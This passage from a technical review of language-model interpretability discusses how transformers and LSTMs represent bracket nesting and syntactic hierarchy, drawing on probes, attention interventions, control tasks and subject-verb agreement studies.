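These results apply as strings grow without bound. Hahn points out that for any given maximum length, some transformer makes no errors, although its number of layers or heads, or the size of its weights, has to grow with that length. Yao and colleagues avoid the limitation by bounding the nesting depth, letting numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the length, and using layer normalization, which rescales each vector and can magnify small differences. The theory therefore doesn't rule out attention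 as the mechanism for clauses nested three deep, but it doesn't show that trained models use it either.

### Different attention patterns for the same task

Early evidence from trained networks was encouraging. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, reported attention maps compatible with a stack. If training normally produced such maps, a researcher could read the nesting directly from them.

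In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers with two layers and one head on strings with two kinds of bracket and a maximum depth of four. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97 per cent accuracy, but most of their attention patterns didn't resemble a stack. The researchers compared 40 training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. On one test string, the average squared difference between two runs' attention patterns was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for random patterns.

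A network can even solve the task with a head that attends equally to every earlier position and so returns the average of their vectors. If an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket have exactly opposite vectors, each matched pair cancels. The average is then proportional to the sum of the vectors for the brackets still open, plus a constant vector for the start of the string. If each combination of bracket kind and depth has its own independent vector, a feed-forward network can work out from this sum which open bracket is innermost.

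Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer network needs a more general form of this cancellation to predict perfectly at every length, if its first layer passes on only each bracket's kind and depth. In practice, networks with their attention fixed to be uniform reached over 99 per cent accuracy. Penalizing failures of cancellation during training also improved models' performance on strings about 16 times longer than those they had trained on.

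In the uniform network, attention gathers the information, but the attention pattern shows nothing about nesting. The resulting vector encodes the nesting as an additive code for the stack. An attention map that looks unstructured is therefore no evidence that a model ignores hierarchy. Wen and colleagues also proved that two large transformers can compute different functions and still agree exactly on any one weight matrix, so individual weights are not reliable evidence either. They object only to drawing conclusions from single parts, not to tracing whole circuits.

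Simplified descriptions of a network can fail in a similar way. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) replaced parts of two-layer bracket models with simpler versions, which matched the originals fairly well on familiar kinds of strings. On strings with new structures, the original models generalized almost perfectly, but the simplified ones deviated considerably from them.

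### Masking one attention edge

The third view therefore needs evidence from interventions. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, by Sharma, Dawes and Raval, compares the effects of removing stored geometry and blocking attention in the same small transformers, each with two layers and one head per layer. The basic task used 20 kinds of bracket and a maximum depth of ten, and four harder versions used up to 40 kinds and maximum depths of up to 18. The main measure was long-distance accuracy, the share of closing brackets predicted correctly when they came at least ten positions after their openers. The models for the basic task scored between 98.2 and 100 per cent.

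The researchers fitted one linear probe for depth and another for tree distance. On the basic task, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. The distance probe's squared error was larger than if it had predicted the average distance every time. One reason may be that, like H-Probes, it fitted plain distances instead of squared ones. The depth probe did better on the harder tasks, explaining 71 to 89 per cent of the variance.

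Attention gave much clearer evidence. At a closing bracket, the second layer's head placed at least 98 per cent of its weight on the correct opening bracket, compared with about 1.3 per cent under an even spread. Sharma and colleagues then blocked only this link. Long-distance accuracy on the harder tasks fell by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, leaving it near zero. Blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014.

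Removing the depth direction from the residual stream did not reduce performance on the harder tasks. To test distance, the researchers removed subspaces of increasing size from the basic model's 64-entry vectors and compared the damage with that from removing random subspaces of the same size.

| Dimensions removed | Loss of accuracy, distance probe's subspace | Loss of accuracy, random subspace |
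|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Random subspaces did more damage than the probe's subspace at every size. A random subspace overlaps slightly with everything in the vector, including the type of bracket the model must output. The probe's subspace apparently contains little of that information. The model can therefore produce the right closing bracket without using distance from these vectors.

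This is weaker than the claim that the model doesn't use distance. The researchers fitted the probes to vectors from the final block and made their cuts in the same layer. If a cut comes after the second layer's attention, it can't affect how attention found the opener. Attention could have used depth and distance to find the opener, as in Yao and colleagues' design, even if later computation doesn't use them.

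A further test led Sharma and colleagues to conclude that attention probably does read the decodable geometry. They removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that an attention head compares to score a pair of positions, and recomputed the scores. The weight on the correct opener fell by 0.78 when they removed eight dimensions and by 0.89 when they removed 32. But they compared these drops with the weak effects of cutting the residual stream, not with the effects of removing random directions from the queries and keys. Random cuts were very damaging elsewhere, so the conclusion is uncertain without that control.

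The researchers also used activation patching to locate the lookup. They changed an opening bracket to the wrong kind, then restored the original vector at the closing position at various stages. Restoring it before the second layer's attention recovered none of the correct predictions, which shows that the opener's kind hadn't reached the closing position by then. Restoring it afterwards recovered all of them, but this was inevitable because no information moves between positions after that step.

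In one training run, the first-layer head did the lookup instead, with similar accuracy. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that training leads to several solutions, although both solutions here relied on attention focused sharply on the opening bracket.

Finally, Sharma and colleagues trained the same architecture on artificial sentences with a subject, up to three prepositional phrases containing other nouns, and a verb that had to agree with the subject. Accuracy was at least 99.2 per cent. Blocking the link from verb to subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs, while the fourth required blocking the link in both layers. These sentences contain no nested clauses, so the task is much easier than agreement in natural text. The researchers acknowledge that, like the bracket task, it depends on retrieving a single earlier token, which favours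 a mechanism based on one attention link.

### A stack code in Pythia-1B

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) report a very different result for Pythia-1B, which was trained on ordinary text and source code. The model has 16 layers, each with eight heads and a feed-forward block. On strings with four kinds of bracket nested up to 16 deep, it predicted the correct closing bracket about 60 per cent of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were often legal too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the correct one highest at 86 per cent of positions.

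By removing components and tracing their effects, Ji and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 components with five stages:

1. The first layer encodes the current bracket.
2. Five feed-forward blocks and three heads in the next five layers update a representation of the stack.
3. Later heads read the kind of bracket that has to be closed.
4. A feed-forward block in layer 11 and several heads turn this into a prediction of a closing bracket.
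5. The last three feed-forward blocks adjust the prediction.

The stack representation is a sum in which each occupied level contributes one vector for being occupied and another for the kind of bracket it holds. With four kinds of bracket, a level needs one dimension for occupancy and three for kind, so six levels take up 24 dimensions. The researchers fitted this 24-dimensional subspace on one set of strings and removed it from the outputs of the stack-updating components on 384 others. Accuracy fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, whereas removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent.

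This is the strongest evidence so far that a language model uses a linear code for nesting. The model's preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one also fell, to 37 per cent of its original strength, so the loss of accuracy isn't just a shift towards opening brackets. The effect also appeared in natural text, where removing the stack subspace lowered accuracy at 177 closing brackets from 83.6 to 58.2 per cent.

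The random controls are somewhat weak, though less so than in the H-Probes experiments. A random 24-dimensional subspace of a 2,048-dimensional space contains only about 1 per cent of the variance. In a related fit to fully nested strings, the stack code accounted for 8 to 13 per cent, so removing it probably deleted more of the signal than removing a random subspace did. Still, 8 to 13 per cent is a small share of the variance for such a large effect.

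The levels of the stack also share directions in the code instead of occupying separate slots. In the fully nested strings, up to 15 levels deep, ten directions captured 95 per cent of the squared size of the fitted vectors, whereas independent slots for 15 levels and four kinds of bracket would need 60 dimensions. This sharing should make a linear reading of the deeper stack less reliable. A linear decoder identified the bottom bracket correctly 79 per cent of the time but the fourth from the bottom only 50 per cent of the time. Guessing would give about 25 per cent.

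Decodability alone would have been weak evidence for this circuit. In strings with two kinds of bracket, a linear probe in layer 2 explained 86 per cent of the variance in depth before the model was trained. A likely reason is that untrained heads attend almost evenly to all earlier positions, so they average opening and closing brackets much as the first layer in Yao and colleagues' design does. By contrast, the probe explained 3 per cent of the variance in distance to the latest open bracket before training and 68 per cent after.

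Pythia-1B also uses attention to find matching openers, but less sharply than the small models do. One head in layer 14 gave the matching opener the most attention in only 18 per cent of cases. When the researchers replaced the opener's key with that of a different kind of bracket at the same position in another string, the average weight on the opener fell from 0.18 to 0.06. The head therefore relies on the content of the opener's vector as well as the opener's position.

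### What could explain the difference

Removing stored geometry had almost no effect in the small transformers and a very large effect in Pythia-1B. Where in the model it was removed probably explains much of the difference. Ji and colleagues removed the stack code from early components, before the later heads could read it. Sharma and colleagues removed depth and distance in the final block of a two-layer model. When they removed the same geometry from the queries and keys, where attention could still use it, the effect was large.

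The two studies also removed different information. The stack code includes the kind of every open bracket, which the model needs to choose a closing one. Depth and distance don't specify the kind. Since long-distance accuracy counts only closing brackets, a model could lose its final record of depth and keep a perfect score. This can't be the whole explanation, however, because Sharma and colleagues also removed a direction for the kind of the top bracket and report a much smaller effect than from blocking the attention link, though they give no exact figure.

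A task whose answers depend on depth gives the opposite result. In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) trained one-layer transformers on strings that interleave several independent sequences, each using a different kind of bracket. Brackets of different kinds may cross, as in `( [ ) ]`, so a closing bracket is legal whenever the depth for its own kind is above zero. Singh trained a linear probe for one of these depths and removed the probe's main direction from the final vectors. The share of strings with no errors fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect. A single error fails the whole string, so this measure is strict, and accuracy at individual positions fell less. Still, the models were clearly using depth, even in final vectors like those where Sharma and colleagues found it unnecessary.

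Differences in training may matter too. A small model trained only on brackets can devote a whole head to finding openers, whereas Pythia-1B learned to handle brackets along with everything else in its training text. Pythia-1B also handles brackets imperfectly, using many components to do so. At one point in training, removing all eight heads of its first layer together did far more damage than the total from removing each one separately, so a researcher who tested only single heads would have missed their role.

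Size alone doesn't predict how concentrated the mechanism will be. *SMolLM* (2026) studies two very small models that write molecules as text, where brackets mark branches, and finds a more localized mechanism in the larger one. In that model, which has 206,000 parameters, removing one head at the first of eight passes through the network raised bracket errors by 23 percentage points without changing other kinds of error. The model with 53,000 parameters relied on several heads, which differed between training runs.

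The evidence is therefore consistent with some components writing depth or stack contents into the residual stream and attention heads using them to find or interpret the right opener. It doesn't show how much each model relies on either part. To compare Pythia-1B with the small transformers, researchers would have to run the same tests on both. They could block the links to matching openers throughout Pythia-1B, and remove a full stack code between the two layers of the small transformers.

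### Correct heads that other components outweigh

A correct bracket circuit doesn't guarantee correct output. In Pythia-1B, the last three feed-forward blocks work against the correct closing bracket on average. Removing the answer-related part of any one of them raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points.

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, found the same kind of conflict in seven language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The task was to complete lines of code such as `print(str(str(123`, which needs three closing parentheses. Runs of one, two, three and four closing parentheses are separate tokens, so the models have to predict the right number in one step. All seven always got one and two right. Most did badly on three and four, and the GPT-2 models never got four right.

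The researchers multiplied each component's output by the model's output matrix to see which of the four tokens it favoured. In CodeLlama-7b, one head in layer 30 was correct almost 100 per cent of the time on all four versions of the task, while the full model averaged 96 per cent. This was unusual among the model's 1,024 heads, of which 27 reached 70 per cent accuracy on only one version and six did so on two. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025), an earlier study of CodeLlama, describes a head in layer 27 that always promotes two closing parentheses, which helps when two is the right answer and does harm when the answer is three or four.

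Each feed-forward neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by a number, so it can only favour the same tokens more or less strongly, or reverse its preferences. One neuron in CodeLlama favours a single parenthesis when its number is negative and both three and four parentheses when it is positive, so it can't distinguish three from four. Rai and colleagues conclude that the models fail because many unreliable components outweigh the few reliable ones.

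To test this, they multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy on three and four parentheses from 0 to about 100 per cent. The other models reached similar scores with at most 60 heads strengthened, except that GPT-2 Small still failed on four. The correct answer was therefore present in these models before the intervention, even when they never produced it.

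In Pythia-6.9b, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads was enough for almost perfect accuracy. In the smaller GPT-2 models, the heads that Rai and colleagues had selected by activation patching were poor candidates for strengthening, since a head can be necessary for a task at its normal strength and still disrupt it when amplified. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening five of these heads, which act at earlier positions, along with ten reliable ones lowered accuracy from about 100 to 4 per cent.

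All the examples came from simple templates, and the researchers acknowledge that synthetic data may exaggerate the benefit. A head could do well on these prompts by counting repetitions of `str(`, without tracking nesting in general. The gap between what one head computes and what the model writes is a problem for the third view too. Reading the right answer from a head's output is still only decoding, and other components can keep that answer out of the text.

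## Whether tree probes measure syntax or word order and vocabulary

Much of the tree of an ordinary sentence can be predicted without any syntax, which is a further problem for decoding. Many edges join adjacent words, and some kinds of word are nearly always linked, such as a determiner and the noun after it. A probe trained on thousands of annotated sentences could learn these regularities and score well on vectors that record little more than each word's identity and position. Hewitt and Manning's baselines, such as a tree that links each word to the next, rule out the simplest versions of this explanation, but they do not rule out a probe that relies on word order and vocabulary together.

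### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed giving the probe a second, meaningless task that it can learn only by memorizing. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it occurred. For the task of finding the word that governs another, they randomly chose whether each vocabulary word would always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

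The probes were tested on the first layer of ELMo. The simplest probe for tags was linear, and the simplest for tree edges was bilinear, which scores a pair of words by hᵢᵀAhⱼ. Both were compared with small neural networks.

| Task and probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tags, network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
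| Tree edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Tree edges, network with one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The two tag probes are equally accurate, but the network probe memorizes far more. On tree edges, even the bilinear probe learned most of the meaningless task, so its 89 per cent accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo than it seems. Hewitt and Liang didn't test the structural probe, but it probably has less capacity to memorize, since it learned random trees poorly in Limisiewicz and Mareček's experiment.

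Selectivity can also distinguish between vectors that give nearly equal accuracy. In part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe reached 96.3 per cent accuracy on Proj0, the untrained network, and 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6 on Proj0 and 31.4 on ELMo. Word identity is easier to read from the untrained network's vectors, so a probe can rely on it more.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. Its own probe scored 74 per cent on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the study's other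 experiments suggested the opposite.

A more serious limitation for trees is that the control task depends on which words occur, not on how far apart they are. A probe that only linked neighbouring words would recover about half of the true edges but few of the control edges, so it would appear selective. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats high selectivity as a sign that the vectors encode the property. For trees, that inference fails unless something else rules out word distance as the explanation.

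### Replacing the familiar words

A probe that has learned syntax should still work on sentences whose words mean nothing. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with Jabberwocky sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. They took test sentences from a treebank of web text and replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that had suitable endings. "The cat that the fox chases moves" might become "The plonk that the drusk bliffs gromes". The correct tree stays the same, and so does the distance between every pair of words.

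They trained two probes on normal sentences, using vectors from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. One was the structural probe, and the other was the version with a parsing loss that Hall Maudslay and colleagues had introduced the year before. The parsing version's attachment score fell by an average of 15.4 points on the invented words. It still beat every baseline, and on BERT it scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that used only each word's identity and position.

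The structural probe did worse. The strongest baseline ignores the words and, for each sentence length, predicts the links between positions that were most common in the training data. BERT's lead over this baseline in rank correlation with the true distances shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's shrank from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

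So both probes rely partly on familiar vocabulary, but it is less clear how much the models themselves do. Maudslay and Cotterell point out that the probes may be responsible, since they were trained only on normal sentences. They would have preferred to train the probes on invented words too, but didn't have enough. The invented words also remove legitimate information. "Bliffs" could be a plural noun or a verb, and a reader has to tell which from context. Running an ordinary parser on the same vectors would show how much of the drop comes from this ambiguity.

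They also argue that undirected trees are too easy to predict. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible undirected trees, some much more common than others. Adding directions and the 36 Universal Dependencies labels raises the number to just over a billion.

### Varying word distance and nesting separately

Word distance and nesting usually increase together, so natural text is poor material for telling them apart. In their 2025 study, Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the structural and Polar Probes on layer 16 of BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, then tested them on 80,000 artificial sentences as well as on natural ones. The artificial sentences had one to three levels of nesting, of three kinds. With two levels, they looked like this:

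- "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves" stacks prepositional phrases.
- "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves" puts each clause in the middle of another.
- "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves" adds each clause at the end.

Putting adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", increases word distance without adding nesting. In such sentences, a word distance of three was enough to lower the probes' accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 percentage points. The tree is as shallow as that of "The mouse moves", so the adverbs should hardly have affected the accuracy of a probe that measured only syntax.

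Nesting separately lowers the probes' accuracy. In centre-embedded sentences, where each clause sits in the middle of another, the innermost subject and verb are always adjacent, like "fox" and "protects". Yet accuracy on that pair fell as the number of levels around it grew, and the trained probes did no better on it than distances between the raw vectors. Accuracy also fell with depth in natural text, and when the governing word was at depth ten, the probes again did about as well as raw distances.

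When word distance and nesting depth conflict, word distance has the stronger effect. Within a centre-embedded sentence, the inner pairs are more deeply nested but closer together, and the probes found them more often than the outer pairs. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the probes captured nested structure. Linking neighbouring words is enough to find "fox" and "protects", but linking "mouse" to "moves" requires keeping track of the nesting.

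A single noun between the subject and the verb was enough to cause errors. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the Polar Probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, and on Llama and Mistral its wrong parses outnumbered its correct ones. BERT, whose vectors draw on the whole sentence, was somewhat less affected. Errors were more common when the two nouns agreed in number, so that either could grammatically be the subject of "moves". Word distance can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both cases. The vectors evidently carry information about which nouns could be the verb's subject, even when the probe's parse is wrong.

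Diego-Simón and colleagues found almost no effect of surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word in its context. They conclude that the probes should generalize better to nonsense than to long or deeply nested sentences. The Jabberwocky result seems to contradict this because the two tests vary different things. A surprising word in natural text is still a known word, with a usual part of speech and other words it usually appears with, whereas an invented word has neither.

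On natural text as a whole, both probes remained far more accurate than raw distances or a baseline built on word distance. The study offers three explanations for their failures. Most edges in the training data join adjacent words, which biases the learned map. The models may also store syntax in a non-linear form that a linear map distorts, or they may not represent the deeper links accurately. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and only the last would be a fault in the models.

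### Scores for each grammatical relation

An overall attachment score averages over relations that differ greatly in difficulty. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, by Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, gives separate scores for 42 relations in newspaper text. With a structural probe on BERT-base, the easiest relations included those inside fixed expressions such as "as well as" and those between a passive verb and its auxiliary. Adverbial clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven", were among the hardest. Frequency doesn't explain the difference, since adverbial clauses are nearly as common in the training data as passive auxiliaries.

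Vigneaux and colleagues explain most of it with the distribution of word distances and the variety of words that can govern the relation. To measure variety, they use a form of entropy that counts similar words as partly the same:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y).

Here p(x) is the share of the relation's edges governed by word x, and Z is the cosine between two words' vectors, with negative values set to zero. If two words each govern half of the edges, H is one bit when their cosine is zero and 0.42 bits when it is 0.5.

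The average logarithm of word distance, its spread and this entropy together account for 74 per cent of the variance in scores between relations in BERT-base, and for 61 to 75 per cent across five models. With the other factors held fixed, doubling a relation's typical word distance lowers its score by about 17 points, and each extra bit of entropy in the governing words lowers it by about 8. Entropy in the dependent words had no comparable effect. The study interprets the effect of the governing words' entropy as a measure of how far the models fall short of representing a relation independently of the particular words in it.

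The regression shows a correlation across 42 relations, and the relations with long links and varied governing words also tend to join whole clauses. Human readers find long links harder too. So the regression shows where the probe fails, but not that the probe uses word distance as a cue.

The probe's accuracy generally fell with distance, but it hardly fell for links between a verb and its complement clause, such as "he needs cookies" in "I think he needs cookies". These links often span more than ten words. The probe did much worse on adverbial clauses, whose links are just as long. This may be because a small set of similar verbs, such as "say" and "think", governs most complement clauses. Familiar vocabulary would then explain the probe's accuracy on the long links.

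The study also fitted a probe to a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on sentences with their words in random order. This model could learn which words occur together in a sentence but not how they are arranged. The probe recovered at most 9.3 per cent of the edges, compared with 81.5 per cent for BERT-base. A random tree over twenty words would include about 10 per cent of the true edges, so the probe did no better than guessing.

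This result rules out the sceptical explanation that word associations are enough for a probe to build a tree, because the probe should then have done much better than chance. The result doesn't help to separate word order from syntax, because training on shuffled text removes both. The probe couldn't even link neighbouring words, which would have scored far higher.

### Differences that the training trees don't mark

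Defenders of the probes have a different kind of evidence, which comes from pairs of sentences that have the same dependency tree and the same word distances but differ in a finer structure that linguists propose. A probe that had only learned to reproduce its training trees would predict the same distances for both sentences. If a probe predicts different distances, the difference must come from the model's vectors.

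*Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models* (Kennedy, 2025) compares sentences like "They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him". The two sentences have identical dependency trees, but in generative syntax, the tradition that began with Noam Chomsky, "wanted" takes a larger clause than "seemed", with an extra layer of structure above "to annoy him". Kennedy trained structural probes on eight models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and applied them to 33,120 such sentences.

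The average predicted distance from "they" to "annoy" was 2.04 with verbs like "want" and 1.82 with verbs like "seem". The distance from "they" to "him" was 2.98 and 2.76, respectively. The distance between "annoy" and "him", which lie inside the clause in both sentences, was 1.50 with both kinds of verb, as the theory predicts. The distance from "they" to "to" should also have differed, but the difference was statistically significant in only two of the eight models.

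Vocabulary can explain these results, although word distance can't, because there were only six verbs of each type, and verbs like "want" differ from verbs like "seem" in meaning as well as grammar. Kennedy replies that syntax and meaning can't be fully separated anyway. That may be true, but in saying so Kennedy concedes much of what the Jabberwocky test was meant to settle.

In *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT's Word Representations*, Kennedy varied the size of the embedded clause in questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" In all three, "what" is the object of the last verb and is one edge away from it in a dependency tree. In a generative tree, the two words are roughly 11, 13 and 15 steps apart. Hewitt and Manning's original probe for BERT-large linked "what" to the right verb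 in 4,034 of 18,252 sentences, and the analysis covers only those.

After controlling for the number of words between them, the measured distance from "what" to the verb was greater in finite clauses like "he ate", which have a tensed verb. In the fitted model, the extra distance grew from about 0.09 at four words apart to 0.26 at ten. The evidence that "him to eat" is further away than "him eat" is weaker than Kennedy suggests, because the same coefficients predict this only when "what" and the verb are more than seven words apart, and predict the reverse when they are closer. The clearest finding is therefore the difference between clauses with and without a tensed verb, which Kennedy acknowledges could explain the results instead of clause size.

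*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, by Chen and Chin, uses the same three types of question in 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It examines a different pair of words, the subject and verb of the inner clause.

| Inner clause | Tree distance | Word distance | Predicted distance, compared with "him eat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "him eat" | 1 | 1 | – |
| "him to eat" | 1 | 2 | longer |
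| "he ate" | 1 | 1 | shorter |

This pattern appeared in all 13 models, at most layers, with changes typically of 0.1 to 0.3. The extra word "to" could explain why "him to eat" is longer, but word distance doesn't explain why "he ate" is shorter than "him eat". A few familiar pairs don't account for the shortening either, because it occurred with all 20 inner verbs in 11 of the models and with at least 18 in the other two.

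Chen and Chin explain the pattern with phase theory, in which a sentence is built in stages called phases, and material inside a completed phase is mostly closed to later operations. In the infinitive, a phase boundary separates "him" from "eat", which should push them apart. A similar boundary separates "he" from "ate", but a larger phase also encloses both words, which should pull them together. The explanation works only if the larger phase has a stronger effect than the boundary, which phase theory doesn't imply. Agreement is a simpler possible explanation, since only "he ate" combines a subject pronoun with a tensed verb.

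They used activation patching to rule out agreement and the extra word as explanations. They ran a model on "What did she expect him to eat?" and replaced the vector at "expect" with the vector at "think" from a matching question. The words whose distance they measured stayed the same. If the geometry depends on the type of clause, this swap should move "what" and "him" apart and "him" and "eat" closer together, and the reverse swap should do the opposite. All four predictions held in 8 of the 13 models. Swapping two verbs of the same type had smaller effects with no consistent direction.

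This is the best evidence for the defenders, because no property of the measured words or their positions changed. It shows that the verb's vector carries information about the clause to come, and that this information shifts later words within the probe's space. But knowing what a verb like "think" usually takes after it is knowledge about vocabulary as well as grammar. The patch also in effect gives the model the ungrammatical sentence "What did she think him to eat?", and some of the shift may reflect the mismatch. The study leaves open whether the models' behaviour relies on this structure.

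### A test with the same words in two trees

The critics have shown that a structural probe's overall score overstates how much syntax it measures. Much of the score comes from familiar words and short distances, and the probe is least reliable on the long links that enclose other clauses. But the critics haven't shown that these cues explain the whole score, since BERT kept a large lead on invented words in one of the two Jabberwocky comparisons. The defenders have shown that the vectors reflect grammatical differences missing from the training trees. The effect they found is a small, consistent shift between clause types, which is a much weaker result than a geometry that encodes a nested tree. A flat label for "finite clause" in the dimensions the probe uses might produce the same shift.

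To decide between them, an experiment would have to change the tree while keeping both the words and the distances fixed. These two sentences come close:

- "The mouse that the cat by the fox watches sleeps."
- "The mouse by the cat that the fox watches sleeps."

The two sentences contain the same ten words, with only "that" and "by" swapped. In the first sentence, "fox" is one edge from "cat" and two from "watches", because the cat does the watching. In the second, "fox" is one edge from "watches" and at least two from "cat". A probe that relied on word pairs and word distances would have to predict the same tree for both. A probe that captured the syntax would place "fox" closer to "watches" and further from "cat" in the second sentence than in the first.

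Using invented nouns and verbs in both training and testing would prevent the probe from relying on familiar word pairs. The training sentences would also need a balance of linked and unlinked word pairs at each distance in the sentence, which a control task could check. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which studies a different kind of probe, shuffles the true labels among vectors at the same position, so the control preserves whatever can be predicted from position alone. A similar control for tree probes would shuffle tree distances among word pairs that are equally far apart in the sentence.

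A model could still get this pair right with a local rule, such as treating any noun after "that the" as the subject of the next verb. The probe would therefore have to learn from sentences with one or two levels of nesting and then find the outermost subject and verb in sentences with three levels, where that rule picks the wrong verb.

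## Subject-verb agreement across nested clauses

Subject-verb agreement tests how a model handles hierarchy from its output, without a probe or annotated trees. In "The cat that the foxes chase moves", the main verb must agree with "cat", not with the nearer noun "foxes". Linguists call "foxes" an attractor because it can attract the verb into the wrong form. The two nouns must differ in number, because if both were singular, "moves" would be correct whichever noun the model followed. The researcher gives the model the words before the main verb and compares the probabilities of "moves" and "move". Guessing scores 50 per cent, and a model that always followed the nearest noun would score zero on sentences like this one.

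Linzen and colleagues popularized subject-verb agreement as a test for neural language models in 2016. Their LSTM was highly accurate, but its accuracy fell as more nouns came between subject and verb (Lappin, 2026, *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*). In 2018, Gulordava and colleagues released LSTMs for English, Italian, Hebrew and Russian, and several later studies examined the internal workings of these models.

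Many ordinary sentences fit both the hierarchical rule and the nearest-noun rule. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) trained transformers to put sentences into the present tense, using only examples that fit both rules. They then tested the models on sentences where the rules give different verb forms, such as "My newt near the elephants ran". Like recurrent networks, the transformers didn't favour the hierarchical rule. So models that do follow it probably learned it from sentences where the nearest-noun rule fails.

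### Long-range and short-range units in recurrent networks

A recurrent network has to carry the subject's number forward in its state until it reaches the verb. In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues looked for the units that do this in Gulordava's English network by setting each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn. Two units mattered far more than the rest, one for singular subjects and one for plural.

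*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) describes how long-range number units in an LSTM store whether a subject is singular or plural. Each LSTM unit has an input gate, which controls what enters its memory, and a forget gate, which controls how much stays there. In a long-range number unit, the input gate opens at the subject and then closes until the verb, so a noun in between can't overwrite the stored number. Other units track the main clause from its subject to its verb and may supply the timing. Short-range units also encode number, but they update it at each new noun or verb. The researchers found the same sparse arrangement in 20 Italian networks. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, removing two units was enough, on average, to reduce accuracy to chance.

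With so few long-range units, a network should be able to keep track of only one subject's grammatical number at a time across other nouns. In "The cats that the fox near the trees chases move", those units store the plural of "cats" until "move". The network then has to track the singular "fox" with its short-range units, which switch to plural at "trees". It should therefore get "chases" wrong, even though "chases" is closer to its subject than "move" is.

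Lakretz and colleagues tested this prediction on Gulordava's Italian network and on 61 Italian-speaking students. The table gives English equivalents of the four sentence types, with the inner verb in italics, and the errors on that verb when the two subjects differed in number.

| Type | Example | Network's errors | People's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive, short | The cats think that the fox *runs* | Almost none | Few |
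| Successive, long | The cats think that the fox near the trees *runs* | Almost none | Few |
| Nested, short | The cats that the fox *chases* move | Many, but fewer than half | More than on the outer verb |
| Nested, long | The cats that the fox near the trees *chases* move | More than half | More than on the outer verb, but fewer than half (p = 0.028) |

On long nested sentences, the network usually gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject, as the mechanism predicts, but it still did better than chance on the outer verb. People also found the inner verb harder than the outer one. But the extra words in the inner clause didn't raise their error rate by a statistically significant amount, so it isn't clear that people fail on the inner verb the way the network does.

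The comparison between people and the network is inexact because their tasks differed. The network chose between two verb forms, while the students read sentences at two words per second and reported any errors they noticed. The students' scores therefore depended partly on how readily they reported errors. The students also had 40 practice trials in each session and feedback after every sentence, and the network had neither.

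### Transformers on nested clauses

Transformers can attend directly to earlier words, so they don't need to hold the subject's number in a small memory. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes et al., 2021) tested whether this allows four sizes of GPT-2 to handle agreement across nested clauses. On short nested clauses, the models almost always chose the right inner verb, and the largest model was close to perfect on both verbs. Adding three words to the inner clause reduced accuracy on the inner verb to below chance.

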